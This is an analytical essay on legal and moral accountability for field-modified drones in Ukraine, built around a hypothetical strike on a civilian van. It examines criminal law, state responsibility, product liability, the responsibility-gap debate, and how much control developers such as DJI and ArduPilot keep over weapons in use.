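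In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress made. The convention's review conference in November did not start those negotiations. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support at the start of the week. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and in the early hours of 21 November the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

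The conference therefore created no binding rule on modified weapons, and any one state can block such a rule in the next round. Buchan argues that a change in a state's legal obligations requires a new review even when the weapon has stayed the same. On that view, if the instrument becomes binding, the states that accept it will have to review weapons already in service again.

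## Who is accountable for a modified weapon

A state that skips a legal review breaches Article 36, but the breach does not determine who is accountable if the modified weapon kills the wrong person. More people shape an attack with a modified drone than shape an ordinary strike, and each can blame someone else. A hypothetical case makes their positions easier to compare.

### The van on the supply road

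A brigade receives manually piloted FPV drones, each with its maker's quality certificate. The brigade's technician installs new firmware so that the drones can use a radio frequency the enemy isn't jamming. A month later, the technician adds guidance modules from another company. The module's manual lists the firmware versions its maker has tested, and the brigade's version is not among them. The commander signs the accounting form for the change. The defence ministry has certified the drone and the module only separately.

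A pilot finds a military truck on a road behind the front and locks the drone onto it from 500 metres. Eight seconds later a jammer cuts the link. A civilian van overtakes the truck, the lock shifts to the van, and the drone hits it and kills the driver. The drone would have stopped when it lost the link under the old firmware, but the new firmware lets the module keep steering. Nobody in the brigade knew about the difference.

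Accountability for the death involves four questions that do not all have the same answer: who caused it, who could have foreseen it, who is legally liable, and who must explain it and compensate the family.

### Cause and foresight

An investigator could begin by asking what would have happened without each change.

| | Old firmware | New firmware |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance module | The pilot loses the picture and the drone crashes short of the road | The same |
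| Guidance module | The drone stops when the link fails | The drone hits the van |

Neither change alone would have killed the driver. The technician made the critical decision to combine them, with the commander's approval. But the death also depended on the ministry allowing units to combine parts freely, the module's lock shifting, and the pilot choosing a truck on a road with civilian traffic. Nearly everyone involved contributed to the death, so causation is a poor guide to blame.

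Foreseeability is a better way to distinguish between the people involved. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the civil law of negligence requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. Here, that harm is a guided drone hitting a different vehicle from the one its pilot marked, so it does not matter that nobody could have predicted that a van would overtake at that moment. They add that people who deploy unpredictable software cannot use its unpredictability as an excuse, because it is part of the risk they should have foreseen.

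| Person or body | What they knew | What they could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Civilians used the road | Whether the drone would stop if the link failed |
| Technician | The firmware was not on the module maker's list | The new response to a lost link, from one test flight |
| Commander | The workshop had altered the drones | Whether anyone had tested the combination |
| Module maker | Locks sometimes shift | Whether units were using unlisted firmware |
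| Drone maker | Units alter its drones | Very little about this module |
| Ministry | Units could combine parts without a test | How often altered drones go wrong, if it collected reports |

The technician was in the best position to find the fault but is not necessarily the most to blame, especially if the commander had demanded 30 drones by nightfall and left no time for testing.

### Criminal law inside the unit

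Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and to cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The pilot probably met the duty to verify by looking at the truck. The choice of weapon is harder to defend, because the brigade used an untested combination on a road with civilian traffic, even though a short flight with the link cut would have revealed the problem. After the first eight seconds, nobody could cancel the attack.

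Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that failing to take precautions breaks the law of war but is not in itself a war crime. An investigator could therefore find that the brigade broke the law without finding anyone who could be prosecuted for a war crime.

A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind, and carelessness is not enough under either the Protocol or the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. Under Article 85(3) of the Protocol, an unlawful attack on civilians is a war crime only if it is wilful and causes death or serious injury. Article 8(2)(b) of the Rome Statute covers intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness,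 which means seeing a risk and accepting it, and international tribunals have agreed. Many scholars think Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which requires intent and knowledge, excludes recklessness.

What the people in the unit knew before the launch therefore makes a great difference.

| What they knew | War crime under the Protocol? | Under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, though a test would have shown the fault | No | No |
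| The lock often moved to nearby vehicles, and they launched anyway | Possibly | Disputed, probably not |
| The drone was practically certain to hit a civilian vehicle | Yes | Yes |

In the invented case nobody knew about the fault, so neither the pilot nor the technician committed a war crime. But Bo and colleagues report an argument that a prosecutor can use a departure from a weapon's manual as evidence of what the user knew or intended. The technician departed from the manual by fitting the module to unlisted firmware, but this is weak evidence because the workshop alters nearly every drone it receives. It shows that the technician knew the combination was untested, but not that the technician knew the drone might hit a van. The evidence would be much stronger if the manual had warned that with other firmware the drone would continue its attack after losing the link.

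The law is also unsettled on whether failing to stop an attack can be a war crime. If the van was visible during the first eight seconds, the pilot may have had time to take back control. Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. The countries that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, so the statute does not include one.

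National law can go further than the treaties. Ukraine's criminal code punishes soldiers who injure someone by breaking the rules for handling weapons (Article 414) and officers whose carelessness causes substantial harm (Article 425). Article 414 requires a broken rule, so leaving units largely free to alter their drones, as Ukraine does, can make careless modifications harder to prosecute. National courts also matter more than the International Criminal Court for Ukrainian soldiers for now. Ukraine joined the Rome Statute on 1 January 2025 but declared under the statute's Article 124 that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals.

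### The commander

Commanders are liable for their own crimes, including those they order. They can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, under Article 28 of the Rome Statute and Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I. Article 28 applies even if a commander only "should have known" about the crimes, which is a much lower standard than intent.

Command responsibility does not cover a commander who never asked whether anyone had tested the drones, because it depends on a subordinate's crime, and in this case there was none. Some lawyers have suggested treating the weapon as the subordinate. Bo and colleagues note that the weapon would then have to be capable of intent, which conflicts with the principle, agreed in the UN talks, that machines cannot be held accountable.

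Timing is another obstacle. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that an autonomous system may produce no information that would warn a commander before the harm occurs. This argument is convincing for the first van. But if the commander hears what happened and launches the remaining drones unchanged, the next death looks more like recklessness, and the conduct to examine is the order to launch them.

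Some lawyers also argue that commanders must keep up with the technology they use. Bo and colleagues cite the view that a commander could be negligent for ignoring a software update that would make a weapon more accurate. In a brigade that changes its own software, installing an update without checking it could be just as negligent.

### The state

The state has the fewest ways to avoid responsibility. The main rules are in the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, which courts widely follow although they are not a treaty. Article 4 makes a state responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, and Article 7 applies this even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A state therefore cannot avoid responsibility by showing that a technician modified a drone without permission. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a conflict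 responsible for everything its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it.

A state can be responsible even if nobody identifies a guilty individual, but there must still be a violation. States have not agreed on which unintended deaths count as breaches of the law and which are accidents. For a weapon modified in the field, the clearest potential violations are failing to take precautions and, if nobody reviewed the weapon with its modification, failing to conduct a legal review. A state that refuses to investigate a credible allegation of a war crime commits a further breach.

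The makers' conduct counts as the state's only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts their conduct as its own. Buying a module is probably not enough to make the state responsible for the makers' conduct. But a state that buys a module without a proper legal review is responsible for its own failure to carry out that review.

The driver's family may struggle to use these rules. Normally an injured state brings a claim against another state. If a Ukrainian unit killed a Ukrainian driver in occupied territory, no foreign government would usually have an obvious claim, so the family would have to rely on national law or a human rights court. Some armed forces also make voluntary payments to victims without admitting liability.

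State responsibility still fits this case better than criminal law. The state could have required a test and a record of every software change, but it permitted the combination without either. It can also pay the family, which a technician probably cannot. But the public bears that expense, and the people who skipped the test may face no consequences. The state could discipline them without proving a war crime.

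### The makers

Under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime is liable only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. The module's maker wanted the drone to hit trucks, so this provision would not apply even if somebody in the brigade had committed a war crime. Bo and colleagues add that work developers finish before a war starts may be too remote from the fighting for the law on war crimes to apply. That is less of an obstacle in Ukraine, where companies, some of them close to the front, design and update their products during the war.

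Civil claims for defective products do not require a criminal purpose, but alteration makes them harder to win. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, illustrates how far a modern law goes, though it does not bind Ukraine, which is outside the EU, and covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 7, a court considers how people can reasonably be expected to use a product and whether the product can learn or gain new features after sale. Under Article 11, a maker is generally not liable if the defect probably arose after the product left its control.

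The drone's maker would have a strong defence, because the drone flew as certified until the brigade changed it. The module's maker is in a weaker position. The lock that shifted was part of its product, and a company that sells to frontline workshops can expect some of them to use unlisted firmware. The list in the manual would help its defence, but less so if the company knew that most buyers ignored it.

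Article 8 of the directive treats someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but only if they then supply it or put it into service commercially. A brigade that alters drones for its own use probably does not qualify. The directive also excludes open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who write free firmware would usually be exempt. In the invented case, that could leave the family without a product claim against the people who made the two decisive changes.

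The remaining claims are even harder to win in wartime, at least in American courts. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over the Iranian airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter. The families had also sued companies that helped build the ship's air defence system, but the court held that the exemption for combat activities in US law protected those companies too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The brigade's drone no longer met any approved specification, but its maker would argue that the military had changed it.

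### The responsibility-gap argument

Several people in the invented case could have prevented the death. Philosophers have worried more about cases in which nobody could. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, the maker's manual describes what the machine will do. This passes control, and with it responsibility, to the operator.
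3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour, so its maker cannot predict it and no manual can fully describe it.
4. Neither the maker nor the operator then has enough control.
5. Nobody can therefore justly bear responsibility for some of the harm such machines cause.

Matthias thought that society would not give up these machines and would have to find another way to deal with the gap. He noted that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of ordinary accidents that are nobody's fault.

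The third premise does not apply to most modified drones, because even if a guidance module contains a neural network, the network normally stays the same until somebody replaces it. Field modification undermines the second premise instead. The brigade has a manual for the module and a certificate for the drone, but neither covers the combination that the pilot flies. The pilot therefore lacks the knowledge that the manual was supposed to pass on, even though the makers no longer control the drone.

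Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against using autonomous weapons at all:

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Otherwise, Sparrow writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin".
2. It is unfair to blame the programmers if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if the weapon makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
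3. It is unfair to blame the commander if the orders did not determine what the weapon chose.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. If a weapon typically leaves nobody to hold responsible, using it is wrong.

Sparrow's argument is about a robot that understands the situation and deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for a commander to control them but are not mature enough to bear the blame themselves. A target lock that slips from a truck to a van is a very different case. Sparrow grants that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place.

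By Sparrow's own reasoning, then, the commander is responsible for the van. But an artillery officer usually knows roughly how far shells stray, while this commander did not know how often the lock would shift. The comparison supports blaming the commander for launching a weapon without finding out how it fails, whether or not it killed anyone.

Other philosophers reject Sparrow's third premise. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) quote Australian military doctrine that offers some support in *Meaningful Human Command*. The doctrine distinguishes what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what a commander does (deciding and leading), so a commander can let others make decisions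 and still have to answer for the results.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This partly answers the complaint about unfairness, because the person volunteers. It works less well if officers cannot refuse, or if they sign without knowing what the workshop has changed. A commander already signs Ukraine's form for altered drones, but the form is a property record, so signing it can hardly be treated as accepting blame for any death.

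The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller gives a different reply. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* (2025) summarises his argument that soldiers who kill civilians by mistake do not commit a war crime either, so autonomous weapons create a new problem only if they widen the existing accountability gap. This is convincing about punishment, since a pilot who flew into the van by hand after mistaking it for the truck would probably also escape conviction. It is less convincing about explaining the mistake, because an investigator can ask a pilot what they saw, while the software's record of the last 12 seconds probably burned with the drone.

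### Whether modification widens the gap

Who is accountable for a modified weapon depends on which kind of responsibility gap is meant. Santoni de Sio and a co-author (2021) distinguish four, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) also sets out. In the first, nobody deserves blame. In the second, nobody can explain why a decision was made. In the third, public bodies give citizens no explanation. In the fourth, nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

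Field modification tends to make blame easier to assign. A large design team may have decided years earlier how a factory-built weapon responds to a lost link. In the brigade, one technician installed the firmware on a particular day for a particular reason, and one commander signed for the module.

Field modification makes harm harder to prevent because it divides knowledge of the weapon among more people. Between them, the module's maker, the firmware's developers, the technician and the pilot had enough information to see the danger, but none of them had all of it. The technician could have obtained the missing information with one test flight, so the failure was due to poor organisation rather than the technology itself.

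A responsibility gap would exist only if everyone had taken reasonable care. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes such cases, in which people do what they can to foresee failures and the weapon still attacks unlawfully. This could happen with a modified drone, but a unit that has run no tests can hardly claim to have taken reasonable care.

The more likely injustice is that the technician takes all the blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest a system who absorbs the blame for a wider failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The technician's name may be the only one on the work, even though others allowed untested combinations and set a deadline that left no time for a test.

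### What an investigator would need

The same records that help a unit decide what to retest would let an investigator reconstruct the attack.

| Record | What it could show | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and settings | Which firmware and module were on the drone | The property form mainly covers physical parts |
| A copy of the exact software | Whether the fault recurs on a test range | The workshop has since replaced it |
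| Video saved by the pilot's equipment | What the pilot marked, and whether the van was visible | Nobody saved it, and it ends when the link fails |
| The module's own log | When the lock moved | The explosion destroyed it |
| The reason for the change and any warnings | Who knew about the risk | People discussed it aloud or in a chat |

Suppose the pilot's video survives but the module's log does not. The investigator can see the pilot mark the truck and can confirm from the wreckage that the drone hit the van, but has no record of the 12 seconds in between. A test with the same configuration could show that the lock sometimes shifts to an overtaking vehicle, which would make that explanation likely but not prove it. If the configuration is also unknown, the investigator cannot choose the right drone to test. Without the video, nobody outside the unit could tell whether the lock shifted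 or the pilot marked the van.

Alcala's piece for the Lieber Institute mentions units' chat groups, which can be better evidence than official forms. A message warning that "the lock jumps when cars pass" could help show that an apparent accident was reckless, if the investigator can prove that the technician read it before the launch. Saved messages would also protect a technician who warned the commander and was ordered to go ahead. But people delete messages and use call signs instead of names, and a firmware file in the chat may differ from the one on the drone.

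In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli recommends records that nobody can secretly alter, showing the software's confidence level, what its decision depended on and whether the decision wavered. Even a complete log would show only what the software registered. If an enemy had fed the weapon's sensors false information, the log could look orderly and still be wrong about what was on the road.

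Bo and colleagues distinguish four types of inquiry: routine checks after a strike, technical safety investigations, administrative inquiries and criminal investigations. A safety investigation would suit the van case best at first, because it could find the firmware fault and ground the brigade's other drones without proving anyone's guilt. Critics say existing military inquiries often trust military sources over civilian ones and treat each incident as a separate event. Such an inquiry could dismiss the van case as a regrettable accident and leave the same firmware in use on the next 30 drones.

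Oktenli's article on accountability for drones in Ukraine in July 2026 mentions no inquiry or prosecution over a modified drone, though it is not meant to be a list of such cases. The UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine has investigated small drones more generally. In May 2025 it concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by repeatedly attacking civilians with drones in Kherson province. Those attacks were deliberate, the operators could see their targets through the drones' cameras, and the commission had both video and witnesses. In the van case, the picture stopped before the drone changed its target, so neither the operator nor an investigator could see the change on video.

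## How far developers control weapons in use

In the van case, neither the drone's maker nor the module's maker knew that the brigade had combined their products with new firmware. Yet under frameworks for military AI, such as the one Kapusta and colleagues propose, developers are expected to monitor and reassess a system in use. They can do this only if they keep some control over their products after delivery.

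### The argument for governing developers

The assumption behind such rules can be written as an argument:

1. The weapon in use is the one its developer released.
2. The developer can prevent changes to the weapon, or at least notice them.
3. The developer learns about failures and can correct them.
4. Rules placed on developers therefore govern how the weapon behaves in war.

This description fits large military aircraft fairly well, but it doesn't fit small drones. When General Atomics' uncrewed fighter crashed, the company knew what software the aircraft was running, found the fault and fixed it.

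Manuti's workshop changes almost every drone it receives, so the weapon in use is rarely the one its developer released. Single components are more likely to stay as released. A guidance module may still run exactly the software its maker tested, but on a drone the maker has never seen. A rule for the module's maker then covers the software but not how the drone flies.

Developers can make some changes difficult, but they cannot reliably detect the rest. In Ukraine, for example, the form for altered drones is a property record, not a report to the manufacturer.

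Developers can correct a failure most easily when the product stays connected to them. Zvook, for example, is a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train its model, and then upgrades all the listening stations remotely. But an attack drone with terminal guidance is meant to work without any link, so its developer cannot monitor or correct it in flight. Someone has to install each update on every drone before launch.

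Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow, because soldiers can use an unmodified product in ways its developer opposes. For example, they can use an unmodified DJI Mavic drone to find targets for artillery.

Developers can lose control of the finished weapon and still have a good deal of influence over it. How much influence they have depends on the product.

### Five powers over four products

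Control over a product consists of at least five powers: specifying what it does on release, restricting it by blocking certain changes or uses, observing how people use it and how it fails, updating copies that people already have, and withdrawing it by stopping those copies from working or cutting off the supply of new ones.

| Power | Closed consumer drone | Proprietary guidance module | Open-source autopilot | Downloadable recognition model |
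|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | The whole drone | The module, but not the drone around it | The official version only | The original version only |
| Restrict | Built-in limits and sales rules | Encryption, activation codes and contracts | Rules for the project's own developers | Licence terms |
| Observe | Little, unless users share data or ask for repairs | Reports from units and drone makers | Public fault reports | Almost nothing |
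| Update | If users install the official update | Through units and drone makers | If users choose the new release | If users download the new version |
| Withdraw | Future supply | Future supply and support | Almost nothing | The download page, but not existing copies |

The developer of a downloadable model has the least control of the four. A recognition model is a file that can keep working for years without any contact with the person who trained it, whereas an open-source autopilot has a community that reports faults and new releases that people want to install. The model's licence may forbid military use, but a licence mainly gives the developer a right to sue, which is of little use against an army at war.

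The developer may not know that the weapon exists. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, write that many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research. The researchers often do not realise that their work may affect combat, or that armed forces may use it without rigorous testing. A developer who does not know about the weapon could not carry out a duty to monitor it.

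### DJI's opposition to military use

DJI has opposed the military use of its products more openly than most companies. DJI (2022) says it does not sell drones for military use, service drones it knows are in military use, or help anyone adapt them. Its distributors have agreed not to sell to customers who clearly plan to use the drones for military purposes, and DJI says it will drop any distributor that breaks the agreement. On 26 April 2022, the company suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, which a spokesperson said was to "help ensure no one uses our drones in combat" (Gordon, 2022).

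*The Ministry of Defence contracted a record number of multirotor drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that orders in January and February 2026 were at least double those of the same period a year earlier. The orders were for DJI's Mavic and larger Matrice drones and for models from Autel, another Chinese company. The ministry lists dropping munitions on infantry and laying mines along roads among the drones' tasks.

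Further contracts followed for 41,000 Chinese drones, 23,400 of them DJI's, according to *The Defense Procurement Agency contracted 41,000 Chinese drones*, a news report based on procurement records. The drones must date from 2024 or later, so they cannot be stock from before the suspension. The contracts include 12 months of warranty and service, which DJI says it does not give to military users. Someone else may provide the service, but the sellers' names are secret. This secrecy also makes it harder for DJI to find out which distributors have broken their promise.

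These purchases show that DJI has not stopped military use of its drones, but they do not show how hard it has tried. The company has a commercial reason to present itself as strictly civilian. After the US Defense Department put it on a list of Chinese military companies, DJI cited the suspension as evidence that it did not belong there. But even a determined company would struggle to stop a customer in a third country from passing a drone on.

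DJI's built-in limits have not given it much control either, since Russia's widely used 1001 firmware removes them.

Restricting supply is a stronger form of control because drones do not last long at the front. If an army lost a third of its Mavics every month and could not replace them, it would have less than a tenth of them left after six months. When supplies tightened in 2025, Yaroslav Honchar, head of the Ukrainian volunteer technology group Aerorozvidka, told RBC-Ukraine that units feel any shortage of Mavics immediately. He did not consider the restrictions critical, however, and the defence ministry is now testing AI-enabled alternatives to the Mavic. Cutting supply would also take away unmodified reconnaissance drones along with the armed ones.

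DJI's refusal to serve military users may also make the drones less safe. A soldier whose altered Mavic behaves dangerously cannot expect help from DJI, so the company is less likely to hear about the fault. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces have no direct influence on how DJI develops the Mavic.

### ArduPilot's code of conduct

The volunteers and companies behind the ArduPilot autopilot have taken a similar position but have even less power to enforce it. The ArduPilot (2018) code of conduct commits the development team not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization" of systems that run the software. Members may not change the code to support weapons, or knowingly design, test or use armed systems that run ArduPilot, even outside the project. The maintainers can reject contributions that break these rules and ban the people who make them.

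ArduPilot's code of conduct binds only people who choose to join the team. The software's licence, the GNU General Public License, allows anyone, including a soldier who downloads the program, to run and change it for any purpose.

Ukraine's security service used ArduPilot in its Operation Spiderweb attack on Russian air bases, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, commented below footage of the attack: "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." ZIR's maker also uses ArduPilot in the search-and-attack system it is developing.

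Some members of the ArduPilot project avoid discussing military use. In a thread on the project's forum, *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, a user asked about jamming and whether anyone was testing the software in Ukraine. One reply warned that weaponising ArduPilot was divisive and against the code of conduct, but still made a general remark about interference. Another said that the project took no part in any war and would not discuss military matters.

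Keeping this distance is consistent with the code, but the developers hear less about how their software fails in armed drones as a result. They still fix faults that civilian users report, and an army can install those fixes too. In effect, they help maintain weapons they have promised not to support and whose use they cannot influence.

### Activation codes and encryption

Companies that make guidance modules for the military have more ways to control their products. The VGI-9 requires a PIN before each mission to activate its targeting function, so an enemy who captures the drone without the code cannot use it. Companies also encrypt their software. CSIS says an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but encryption makes developing an equivalent system much slower.

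Both protections are aimed at the enemy. A Ukrainian crew has the PIN, and entering it does not trigger a check of the drone's firmware, camera or payload. Encryption probably discourages friendly workshops from rewriting the module's own software, which helps keep the maker's test results valid for that part. But neither protection would have saved the driver of the van, because the brigade was entitled to use the module and the relevant change was to firmware outside it.

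A maker could design its module to disable target lock if it detected firmware the maker had not tested. That would have prevented the driver's death. But a unit may have installed the firmware because the enemy was jamming its old frequency, and losing target lock could get soldiers killed on a stretch of front with no civilians nearby. Units would also soon buy a less restrictive module. A warning on the pilot's screen seems a better compromise, because the unit could still decide to fly but could not later claim that nobody knew the combination was untested.

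Closed software also makes some problems harder to solve. Neither a technician nor a specialist advising on a legal review can read encrypted code to find out why a target lock jumps from one vehicle to another. If the company goes out of business, there may be nobody left who can correct the fault.

### Control through training data

The Ukrainian state has a means of controlling recognition software that most developers lack, because it holds a huge collection of combat footage. Its defence ministry's platform, Avengers Labs, lets developers train models on 5 million labelled battlefield images. Companies must sign a licence agreement to use the platform, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

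The ministry has let developers train models there without giving them the footage. CSIS described an early version in which vetted developers used selected parts of the collection inside a protected environment. In March 2026 the government opened the footage to allies as well as Ukrainian companies. According to *Ukraine is the first country in the world*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, they would train their models without direct access to sensitive databases.

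Britain joined in September. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that British companies cannot download the data, which the ministry anonymises and releases after a delay. Denmark followed in November. It will develop models with Ukraine for both countries' forces, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026).

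Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, says instead that allies have "direct access" to more than two million hours of footage. The ministry's description is more detailed and probably more accurate. The difference matters because the ministry could close an account on its own platform but could not take back a downloaded copy.

In *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) point out that the ministry can change or withdraw access, and that partners who leave lose the new footage they need to keep their models current. But Steckler and Winter-Levy doubt that Ukraine could credibly threaten to cut off a much more powerful partner it depends on.

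This arrangement controls the footage much better than it controls the finished models. A model has to leave the platform before it can be used on a drone, and from then on people can copy the file. The licence may limit what a company does with the model, but the ministry would have to find out about a breach to enforce those limits.

Withdrawing access only stops the developer from training a model on new footage; it does not switch the model off. CEPA, an American think tank, notes that Russian crews fit cages and improvised armour to their tanks, which a model trained on older images may not recognise. A weapon with an outdated model can still fly and attack, so letting the model go out of date is a poor way to make the weapon safe.

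The platform would be more useful for safety if the ministry tested each model before releasing it. Its Avengers team already measures errors such as false alarms on a separate set of test images, which includes tanks under camouflage and netting. The ministry could add many images of civilian vehicles and set a maximum error rate.

There is no public sign that the ministry does this. The entry criteria on its website cover a company's owners, location and sanctions status, not the accuracy of its models, although the full government resolution may go further. The ministry also has a military reason not to be too strict, because it wants more autonomy. In one of the two common uses it describes for these models, an unmanned system is sent into an area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic".

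A test at the platform would also miss developers who never use the platform. ZIR's maker trained its model on publicly available data, and a hobbyist could do the same.

### Developers who work closely with units

Some developers keep more influence than these cases suggest. For example, some manufacturers correct later batches after talking to Manuti's workshop. ZIR's maker collects comments from new pilots and offers training on its system through drone schools, so it has some say in how crews use the module as well as how the module works.

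Skydio, an American drone company, learned about its drones' failures mostly by visiting Ukraine. Its X2 drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming made it unreliable there. Company staff travelled to Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to correct the problem, though this required a new model, the X10D. CSIS says that Skydio has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

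Correcting faults in later batches works better for expendable drones than for most products. A car manufacturer may have to recall faulty cars because people would otherwise keep driving them for years. But if a brigade uses up its drones in a month, a corrected batch can replace the faulty one in that time without anyone installing an update. However, crews use up the faulty drones by launching them at targets, so if the fault affects what a drone hits, people may die before the corrected batch arrives.

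Units can also report only the failures they notice. A developer in close contact with them will therefore probably learn about poor handling, but may not learn about harm to civilians.

Field modification therefore weakens the argument for governing developers but does not defeat it. Rules for developers can improve the product a unit starts with, the warnings in its manual and how quickly known faults disappear from new batches, but they cannot determine how the unit's own combination of parts will behave.

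### Where to place the duties

Someone else has to take on the duties that developers cannot fulfil.

| Who holds the duty | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the product and can correct its design | Cannot test combinations it does not know about |
| Modifier | Knows what is on the drone | Lacks time, test data and often the source code |
| State | Can pay for tests and compare results from many units | Is far from the workshop and wants weapons quickly |
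| All three | Each can do what it does best | Each may assume that another has done the test |

Holding developers solely responsible would be hardest on those who never meant to make weapons. ArduPilot's volunteers, for example, could not publish their software and also guarantee that no army would use it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry about this kind of effect, arguing that because civilian AI is so easy to adapt for military use, governments have an incentive to overregulate research, for instance by limiting what scientists may publish.

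The European Union's AI Act of 2024 offers a civilian model for moving duties to a modifier. Its main rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, apply to the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if it is still high-risk after the change. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it changes the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the Act's requirements. The original provider is no longer the provider of the modified system, but it must give the new provider the necessary information and technical access.

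The Act does not cover the drones in this war, because Article 2 excludes AI systems, modified or not, that are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

A military rule modelled on Article 25 would fit the van case well, because neither side could see the fault alone. The module's maker had listed the firmware it had tested, and the brigade used different firmware. The brigade would therefore take over the provider's duties, including the duty to check the modified system, and the maker would have to give it the information it needed, such as what the module does when the link fails.

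The rule would need changes before an army could use it, partly because it gives makers a reason to test fewer firmware versions. A company that tests its module with ten versions remains responsible for all ten, while a company that lists only one can treat any other version as the customer's modification. The state could correct this when it buys modules by requiring makers to test them with the firmware that units use most.

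Article 25 also releases the original provider from the duty to help if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. DJI and ArduPilot's developers have similarly said that their products should not be turned into weapons. The exception would be fair to them, but units would get the least help with products not designed as weapons.

The biggest problem is that a brigade could not do all the work of a provider, which includes managing risks, writing technical documentation and monitoring the system in use. A military version should place the legal duty on the state, which is already responsible for what its soldiers do, and let it divide the work. Workshops would record their changes and run short tests. A national centre would test the most common combinations and send the results to every unit. Manufacturers would say which firmware they had tested and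 pass on reports of dangerous faults.

Such a rule would also have to define which weapons it covers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose judging military AI by what it does rather than by labels such as "autonomous". They want stricter oversight of any system that depends on machine learning, carries the associated risks, and helps to choose targets or apply force. This test would cover a recognition model even if a soldier had trained it in a workshop. However, the test would have to apply to the whole drone, because the firmware that caused the trouble in the van case probably contained no machine learning.

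Ukraine's defence ministry could introduce much of this without a new treaty. It already certifies guidance modules, so it could require makers to supply a list of tested firmware and a contact for reporting faults before it certifies one. Free software such as ArduPilot has no seller to hold to this requirement, so the ministry would have to pay engineers to test the versions that units fly.
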